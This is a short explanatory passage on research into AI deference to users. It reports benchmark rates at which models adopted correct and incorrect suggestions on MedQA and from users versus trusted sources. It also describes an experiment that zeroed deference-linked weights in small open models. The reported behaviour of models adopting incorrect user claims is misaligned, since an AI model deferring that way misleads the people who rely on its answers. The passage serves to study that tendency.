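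Models differ widely in how well they distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones. In *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), models that had first declined to answer received either a correct or an incorrect suggestion. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 adopted about 90% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the incorrect ones. Three Qwen 3 models adopted 45–50% of each.

A model can appear robust here because it rarely changes its answer for any reason, like a model that always says "No" in a yes-or-no test. In a comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

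Reducing deference can also make a model less responsive to good evidence. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.
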